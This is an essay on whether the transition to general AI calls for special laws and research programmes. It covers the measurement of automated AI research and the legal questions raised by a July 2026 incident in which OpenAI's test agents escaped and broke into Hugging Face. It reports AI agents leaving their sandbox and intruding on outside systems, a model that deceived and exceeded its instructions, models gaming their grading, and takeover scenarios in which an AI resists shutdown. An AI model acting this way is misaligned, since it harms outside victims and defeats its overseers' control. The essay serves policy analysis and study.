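# Special laws and research programmes for the transition to general AI

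## The expected transition to general AI

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. The transition to general AI is the period in which companies develop such systems, the systems spread, and society changes as a result. Many people expect the transition to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and perhaps much faster. Some of them think it needs its own laws and technical research. Others think that existing laws on products, companies and crime are enough, along with the research that scientists would do anyway.

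### Four terms

A general AI could draft a sound contract, trace the fault in a failing pump from its sensor readings and plan a drug trial, each about as well as a professional in that field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not general AI, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. A system would qualify if it outdid the leading figures in law, engineering, medicine, mathematics and military strategy as easily as an expert outdoes a beginner, but not if it only matched good lawyers, engineers and doctors.

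Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems, is a kind of work rather than a level of ability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts a small case described by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which Claude found out why a software pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

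Recursive self-improvement adds a loop in which a model builds a better successor, that successor builds a better one still, and each round draws on the gains of the last. Repairing one pipeline falls far short of that. Usage varies, though. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues use the phrase for the automation of AI research itself, which makes it easy to mistake news of automation for evidence of a runaway loop.

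A company might automate most AI research with systems that know little law or medicine, so AI could be improving AI before anyone has general AI. General AI might also arrive while people still direct all AI research.

### Why people expect a very large change

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other tasks. General AI could do most of those other tasks too, at least the intellectual ones. It would also be easy to copy. Raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years, but a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. If the copies can do research, the number of people no longer limits the amount of research, which has produced much of the growth in living standards since the industrial revolution.

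The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that can do research could drive a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. Human research effort grows by a few percent a year, while the effort that AI can supply multiplies each year, because companies keep adding chips and getting more out of each one. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at AI's pace, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would do so for long enough to outrun the tendency of discoveries to get harder. Decisions would also come closer together. If a century of change fits into five years, a development that once took five years takes three months, while parliaments, courts and treaty talks still run at human speed. The step from ideas to technology is the most open to doubt,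 since drug trials and power plants take time however good the ideas behind them are.

Past experience also gives some reason to expect a slower change. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life mostly went on as before when computers became able to hold a conversation, a milestone people had discussed for decades. AI capabilities can advance much faster than society changes, and how large that gap will be this time is central to the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology.

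### The feedback loop and what could slow it

The loop starts when a company trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work. Using many copies of the model, the researchers try more ideas and lose less time to broken code. Some of the ideas work, which makes the next model better or gets it finished sooner. That model can do a larger part of the work, and the loop repeats.

Whether the cycle speeds up or fades depends on how much faster each new model makes research and how much harder each further improvement is to find. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months and each new model makes research one and a half times as fast. If improvements get no harder, the next generation takes eight months, the one after that a little over five, and the one after that under four. If each improvement instead takes twice as much work as the last, the generations take 12, 16 and about 21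 months. AI still helps a great deal in this case (without it they would take 12, 24 and 48 months), but progress slows. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research, even by a lot, therefore does not by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well models choose experiments, cites forecasting work on a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI-made improvements to software become self-sustaining even though nobody adds chips.

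Computing power is the most obvious limit on the speed of AI research. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can produce more ideas without adding the chips needed to test them. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Even where chips are plentiful, research takes time, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and measurements of physical processes have to wait for those processes to happen.

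Kirgis and colleagues generalise the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some parts get faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Speeding up half the work a hundredfold does not quite double the overall pace. Speeding up nine-tenths of it by the same factor makes the whole about nine times as fast. The pace therefore depends more on the few things AI cannot yet do than on the many it can, and nobody knows in advance which those few will be. Kirgis and colleagues note that hardly anyone foresaw energy supply as a constraint until companies began to spend hundreds of billions on data centers.

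Slow adoption would hold back the wider economy much more than it would hold back the loop, because AI companies are the first users of their own tools. Adoption at OpenAI has been fast. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, recently doubled about every month.

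Companies and governments could also slow the loop on purpose, which people in the field call pacing. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* for avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight while people remain unsure how to make AI systems act as intended.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

OpenAI announced in its September report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

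On November 18 the company followed with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI reports. The rates vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

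The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The mix of delegated tasks also changed between March and October. The success rate would rise if models improved or if researchers learned which tasks to delegate, and the figures do not separate these effects. The measurements are also imprecise. For its January-to-July figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. In those data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so "unaided" is an important qualification in the November figures.

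OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still complained about the agents' research judgment. They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

Such judgment matters more if computing power is the main constraint, because a researcher who picks better experiments gets further with the same chips. TasteVal measures part of this judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and split the work between two agents. The model under test, the "Researcher", proposes experiments and interprets the results but cannot run code. A "Coder", always the same model, runs the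 experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The score is a ratio of computing time, so if the best human attempt needs 20 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 10, the model scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. The leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every fourteen months before then. The researchers trust this trend more than any single model's score because there are only eight tasks and results vary enormously between them.

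A second measure in the same study covers only the quality of the final result, not the computing time. On this measure, the models' scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of a break in December 2025. This suggests that models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, while their best answers have kept improving at the old rate.

The test conditions were also easier than those of real research, because every task came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The strongest human experts repeated experiments to check whether a gain was noise, but the models seldom did. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but the human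 experts' submissions contained none either, so this is limited evidence of a gap between models and people. TasteVal also does not test the choice of which problems are worth solving. If that skill improves more slowly, the three-month doubling overstates how fast research judgment as a whole is improving.

When Jaffe and Sherburn fed their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, which seems right because the trend is less than a year old.

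Kirgis and colleagues tested the messier kind of research directly. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished AI papers from the papers' authors and gave each question to an agent, which had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to write its own paper. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them early because of poor or synthetic data. They responded to criticism by adding caveats, and they stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and a better set-up around the same models might have used the time and money better. Still, TasteVal could hardly detect these failures, because its problems and scores are ready-made.

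None of these studies measures whether AI assistance makes the next models arrive faster or turn out better. The evaluation group METR came closer in an 11-week study of Anthropic, in which it examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speedup within a year. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration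 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubling of pace is large by the standards of most industries and more than some specialists had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling is compatible with both versions of the illustration above, in which the gaps between models either shrink or grow.

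### Four separate questions

Someone who takes the transition seriously still has four questions to answer:

- Are laws made specially for the transition justified at all?
- If they are, which ones?
- Is technical research made specially for it justified?
- If it is, which programmes?

Whether the transition needs special laws, whether a particular law is a good one, and whether the transition needs special research are separate questions, though people often argue as if a yes to one settled the others. A legislator might be sure that the transition needs its own laws and still think that requiring a licence for every large model is a bad law. The case for special laws also needs more evidence than the case for special research, because a research grant costs money but forbids nothing, so a person could consistently fund the research today and wait on the laws. Supporting special laws but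 not special research is harder to defend. A law that requires developers to show that a model is safe needs a method for showing it, and where no such method exists, supporters of the law have reason to support the research too.

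## What would make a law specific to the transition

Whether the transition needs special laws depends partly on which laws count as special. Some laws apply to AI without addressing the transition itself. These include ordinary laws, such as a century-old rule that a judge uses to order an AI company to pay damages, and laws about AI as it already exists, such as a requirement that companies label their chatbots as machines.

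### Three grades of law

General law, which includes tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), computer-crime law and product-safety law, binds everyone, including AI companies. AI-specific law imposes duties on AI systems or their developers because the technology is AI. Transition-specific law imposes duties because lawmakers expect general AI.

A law is specific to the transition if it would lose its purpose were AI to stop improving. A limit on automated AI research meets this test. A duty to label AI-generated images would still have a purpose, so it is specific to AI but not to the transition. Tort law would carry on unchanged and is specific to neither. The classification depends on the reason for the duty, and legislators often vote for the same clause for different reasons, so many real laws fall between two of these categories.

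Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that Paul Hebert is suing OpenAI over psychological harm that he attributes to ChatGPT. His product-liability claim plainly relies on general law. Florida's case against the company is harder to classify. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on a consumer-protection statute and on common law. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports that in September the Attorney General asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. The case therefore uses general law to seek a remedy that campaigners want for the transition.

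California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, is AI-specific. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Large developers must also regularly send the state their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (O'Melveny, another law firm). This duty is a borderline case of a transition-specific rule. It covers today's models, but a model used only inside the company worries the public mainly because it might escape control or take over the company's AI research.

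"Pacing the Frontier", a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, makes a clear transition-specific proposal. It urges the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports. A borderline proposal comes from LawAI, a legal research institute, whose recommendations for amending SB 53 appear alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Developers would have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model contributes through automated AI research. These are ordinary kinds of harm, but hardly anyone would single out automated AI research as a cause without expecting it to become important.

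### The law of the horse

The best-known objection to making law for one technology at a time comes from *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), in which the US appeals judge Frank Easterbrook argued that lawyers should not treat the internet as a legal subject of its own. He compared it to a course on horse law. Many cases concern horse sales, horse racing or people kicked by horses, but collecting them would teach students little, because general subjects such as contract law, for the sales, and tort law, for the kicks, already explain them. Easterbrook also doubted that legislators would write good rules for the internet, since they had not yet worked out good copyright rules for the photocopier, which everyone understood, and computer networks were changing much faster. He advised them to make general rules clear, especially property rights, and let people bargain from there.

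His doubt about legislators applies with extra force to the transition, because they would be writing rules for systems that nobody has built yet.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He accepted that a special subject has to teach something general, and argued that the internet did. Law constrains people alongside social norms, prices and what he called architecture, the way a place is built. In a shop, the seller can usually see that a buyer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is easy to apply. On the internet of the 1990s, the seller could not see the buyer, so the same ban was much less effective. Legislators could restore its effect by changing the architecture, for instance by requiring software that lets sellers check a buyer's age.

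Lessig's example can be used to test whether general law works for AI. Many rules depend on facts that nobody wrote into them because they had always been true, such as the fact that somebody intended each burglary. If a technology makes such a fact false, the rule stops working. Finding such a rule does not refute Easterbrook, because the legislature may be able to repair the general rule without writing a separate one for AI.

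### Technology-neutral and technology-specific rules

A technology-neutral rule defines conduct or harm regardless of the tools used. A company cannot escape it by redesigning a product, and it does not need rewriting with every new invention. But it is often vague, and courts may need years to settle what it requires. A technology-specific rule can specify exactly what developers must do, but it becomes outdated as the technology changes.

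According to LawAI, the drafters of the European Union's AI Act first wrote rules for AI systems with a particular purpose, then added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. That chapter reuses a definition of "serious incident" written for those earlier systems, which poorly fits a cyberattack by a model.

Neutral rules also have a weakness. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, covers break-ins with any tool, but its drafters assumed that a person would choose to break in and did not prepare for a tool that picks its own targets.

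A rule can also be specific to AI but neutral about the kind of AI. LawAI recommends this approach for Germany's planned AI security institute, saying its remit should not depend on today's model designs, but warns that too broad a definition could overextend the institute.

### The July 2026 incident: negligence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and, without being told to, broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

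To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. The court judges the people who set up the test, so it can ignore what the agents intended. OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His complaint alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The incidents that matter for foreseeability are those OpenAI knew about before July. LawAI mentions a May incident in which OpenAI agents misused a public software registry,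 but its relevance depends on when the company found out.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That reply could hurt OpenAI's defence in a negligence case, because the harm was easier to foresee if every lab knew of the problem, and common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court needed no special law on radios to hold tugboat owners liable for lacking working ones at a time when most tugs had none.

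OpenAI could not defend itself against a civil claim in California by saying that its agents acted on their own, because a section of the state's Civil Code has barred that defence since January, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The company could still dispute that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, which makes this case easier than one in which a customer runs another company's model. In that situation, the victim might sue either company, and the two might sue each other.

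Harm is probably the weakest part of a negligence claim. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, so much of its loss may be the cost of investigation and repair. California courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's supreme court rejected negligence claims from businesses that lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. A judge might treat an intrusion as property damage, but Hugging Face could not rely on that.

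Bonta relies on other general law, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. He wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, each entity would owe $1.75 million. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, so an order to change how it tests models would matter more.

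### Whether hacking law covers an unintended break-in

Criminal law fits the incident less well. The CFAA punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. Federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but OpenAI's staff meant to run a test inside their own systems. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, says he would not pursue a CFAA charge as the statute stands.

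Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that a provision on recklessness might apply. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless. But the provision still requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless.

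The precedents they cite have the same limitation, because both involve deliberate access to computers, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers. In 2021 a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged a car's system. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update the car, even if neither wanted the damage.

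Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the published accounts of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". US courts can attribute an employee's crime, including the intent behind it, to the employer. But an AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no intent for a court to attribute.

Repeated incidents might narrow this gap. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that after several break-ins a company can hardly say it did not know its agents might do this. That argument works better for negligence than for the CFAA, because knowing that a test may go wrong is not the same as intending the result. California's own computer-access law may apply more broadly, since it also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has sued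 OpenAI on that basis, alleging that staff either knew or were wilfully blind. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

No court has yet decided how to establish intent when an AI system rather than a person causes an intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Intent is also a problem in British law, because the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system (*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face*, 2026).

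### What a regulator could have done beforehand

No regulator stopped the test, and probably none could have. Bonta can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice before it does more harm, but only if he knows about it, and he didn't announce his investigation until September.

The July incident triggered no duty under SB 53, though OpenAI disclosed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. LawAI explains that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require serious physical harm or damage on a very large scale, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a material rise in catastrophic risk. A report under SB 53 could not have prevented the break-in, because it would have come afterwards.

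OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but it was unclear whether it had to. The only part of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident that plausibly applies is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical property. The European Commission reads the definition as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind the courts. The agents behind most of the attack also ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the Act may not cover such a model on its own. LawAI thinks the Act probably covered the incident because it also involved a second model, which OpenAI released to the public that month.

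Export controls are the one general power the US government has that can work in advance. Alan Rozenshtein, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, argues that they already serve as a de facto kill switch for frontier models, with serious due-process problems. They can hold up a release, but they are a poor way to supervise a test on a company's own computers.

Existing law does influence companies beforehand through the threat of lawsuits. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and who approved the decision. Having to write this down may make a company think harder about whether to run the test.

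### The gaps that remain

On a generous reading, existing law lets victims seek damages, lets attorneys general seek court orders and perhaps covers wilfully blind managers. But a company that carelessly runs agents that break into other people's computers is still largely free of criminal liability. Congress could close that gap by making it a crime to recklessly operate software that does this, without mentioning AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have instead proposed to make operators and developers of AI agents specifically liable, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. However, a general recklessness offence could catch security researchers, and many people in cybersecurity already thought the CFAA too broad.

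Legislators could also let victims of an intrusion recover the cost of dealing with it, or go further and impose liability without fault, as Ohm suggests for the gravest harms.

Reporting rules need a more thorough change. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that lost the data to give notice, but it may not know that anyone broke in. Cohen and colleagues recount that when Anthropic found its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, two of the organisations had not noticed. A general law could require anyone whose software enters another's system without permission to tell the victim and a regulator. That law would not cover an agent that defeats its developer's controls but never gets out, because there is no outside victim to tell. Regulators would learn of such near misses only if the law required AI developers to report them, and that requirement would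 be specific to AI.

None of these repairs would be specific to the transition, so the July incident is better evidence for fixing general law and AI reporting rules than for slowing AI development. The gap that only a transition-specific law could fill is conduct that wrongs nobody when it happens. For example, a company that hands most of its AI research to its own models does not break into anyone's computer or deceive customers by doing so. If the result causes harm, tort law offers damages afterwards, but the losses may be far larger than the company could pay. A judge can sometimes forbid conduct that threatens harm, as Florida's attorney general hopes one will, but normally requires evidence that the harm is likely, and people dispute that evidence for general AI.

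## The case for special laws and the objections to it

The argument for transition-specific laws has five premises:

1. The transition to general AI is likely enough to plan for.
2. Some of its harms would be severe and hard to reverse.
3. Competition stops AI companies from taking enough care on their own.
4. Existing law does not correct this.
5. A special law would do more good than harm.

The argument depends on all five, but each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and they affect one another. Someone who thinks people could permanently lose control of AI might support a law even if the chance of that is a few percent, while someone who expects only harms that society can repair would want those harms to be much more likely before supporting one.

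### Whether the transition is likely enough to plan for

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for doubt. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that a new AI method changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, and better AI does not remove most of these limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

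Paul Christiano expects something much faster. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if companies do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and well above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions. In a Toronto lecture a week earlier, quoted in Wells (2026), *Driverless*, he called a takeover within three years a high risk, and "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.

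These numbers are one expert's judgments. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the risk is the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that people then lose control of it. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a takeover risk above 10% therefore imply a chance of losing control above 30%. Someone who instead puts superintelligence within a year at one in fifty, and loss of control if it arrives at one in ten, gets a takeover risk of 0.2%. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of when superintelligence arrives.

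The two sides therefore make different predictions. Christiano sees a reasonable chance that within a year companies will build systems much better than people at almost everything. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they expected the world of 2027 to look pretty much like the world of 2025. They also predict, as Christiano does not, that people will keep an essential part of the work even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan describes that part as the hard-to-define work between tasks. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver software only moderately faster.

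Much of the year's news cannot settle this dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Their position is consistent, but nobody can test it by watching capabilities alone. Better evidence would come from inside the AI companies, where one could see whether progress kept its pace or stalled if people withdrew from more and more of the research.

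A law for the transition could be justified even if Christiano's estimates are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and put no probabilities on the alternatives, so it leaves open how likely a much faster transition is, and planning depends on that likelihood. A fast transition may be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, just as a town council may build a flood wall when it thinks a flood is unlikely in the next decade.

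Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and think limits outside AI systems would stop recursive self-improvement from producing superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project call this their biggest disagreement with the two, because they expect a self-improvement loop within two to ten years that would overturn such limits. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. If the best-known sceptic accepts that such a discontinuity is a serious possibility, the transition seems likely enough to plan for, though this doesn't settle how much the planning should cost.

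### How severe and lasting the harm could be

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it quite possible that many people would die. Even if nobody died, people would no longer govern themselves.

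Christiano thinks the danger could arise because training rewards models for high scores, not for actually helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A government that noticed the problem late might find it hard to act. Christiano said in a lecture that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If the government then tried to shut the system down, the public could not tell whether the problem was the AI or a government or company abusing it.

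Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this is not especially hard. They would rely on external limits that a system could not overcome by improving its own design. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI system would find it harder to recruit allies, though it might not need to deceive people it could pay or people who already opposed the government.

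The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems, gives some support to each side. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, yet these agents did their damage during a test. But the damage was small and the victims recovered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns against taking comfort from that in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His estimate depends on attackers gaining more from the next models than defenders do, which nobody has shown.

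The harm from theft depends much less on such forecasts, and it lasts, because a company cannot take back its models or methods once somebody has copied them. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. A thief could keep developing the technology even if the original company slowed down for safety.

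There is fair evidence that AI systems can cause harm their developers did not intend, but little direct evidence that the harm would be permanent. The claim that it would be rests mainly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. That reasoning is plausible, because a system far more capable than its overseers could anticipate their attempts to stop it, but reasonable people can disagree widely about how much weight to give it.

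### Restraint and competition

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. People had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI therefore withheld a more capable product for safety reasons, although no law required it to.

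However, OpenAI gave up less than it seems, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. OpenAI also still had a new flagship model to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision shows that a company will hold back a model whose faults would hurt its own customers, but it is weaker evidence that a company would hold back a model that works well for customers and makes a later loss of control more likely.

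In that second case, competition can make care irrational for each company. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the careful one gains 1. Each company gains 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and gain 2 instead of 3. A law that reduces any racing company's gain by more than 1 makes care the better choice for both.

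Company leaders describe their own situation in similar terms. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Anthropic is taking one step of his plan alone, by giving outside evaluators access much like that of its employees. He argues that limiting the rate of progress requires coordination between companies, and that some forms of coordination need government support. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has likewise argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The article also describes a stronger example of restraint than the shelved release. OpenAI says it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position.

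These leaders have an interest in saying that they cannot slow down alone, because it excuses them for carrying on. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public" (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Christiano thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Perhaps the companies could do more than they admit, but if they can slow down and choose not to, the case for a law is no weaker. Their voluntary pauses show that competition limits restraint without eliminating it, and the limit will matter most when a pause would have to be long.

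### Existing law and informal deals

Existing law might be enough, even with its gaps, if officials enforced it more vigorously. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

The Trump administration has often preferred arrangements with the companies. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with each customer approved individually, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. It also issued an executive order for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Such arrangements are quick and easy to change, which helps when the technology moves faster than Congress.

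Informal deals can also fail abruptly. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) leaves open whether the order was wise, but objects that the threat apparently surprised the government, which then improvised with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Informal deals also bind a company only while it wants to cooperate, and the next administration can drop them.

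Enforcement and informal deals both work best when harm has already happened or when a company wants to sell a model. Bullock thinks that "perfectly legal" development could itself create serious risks to national security and public safety. Officials who must rely on goodwill may not hear of such risks in time. The claim that existing law falls short therefore seems sound for what companies do before release, but weaker for ordinary harms to customers, where better enforcement might be enough.

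### Whether a special law would do more good than harm

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, lists three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and raise the bar for justifying it: the intervention restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

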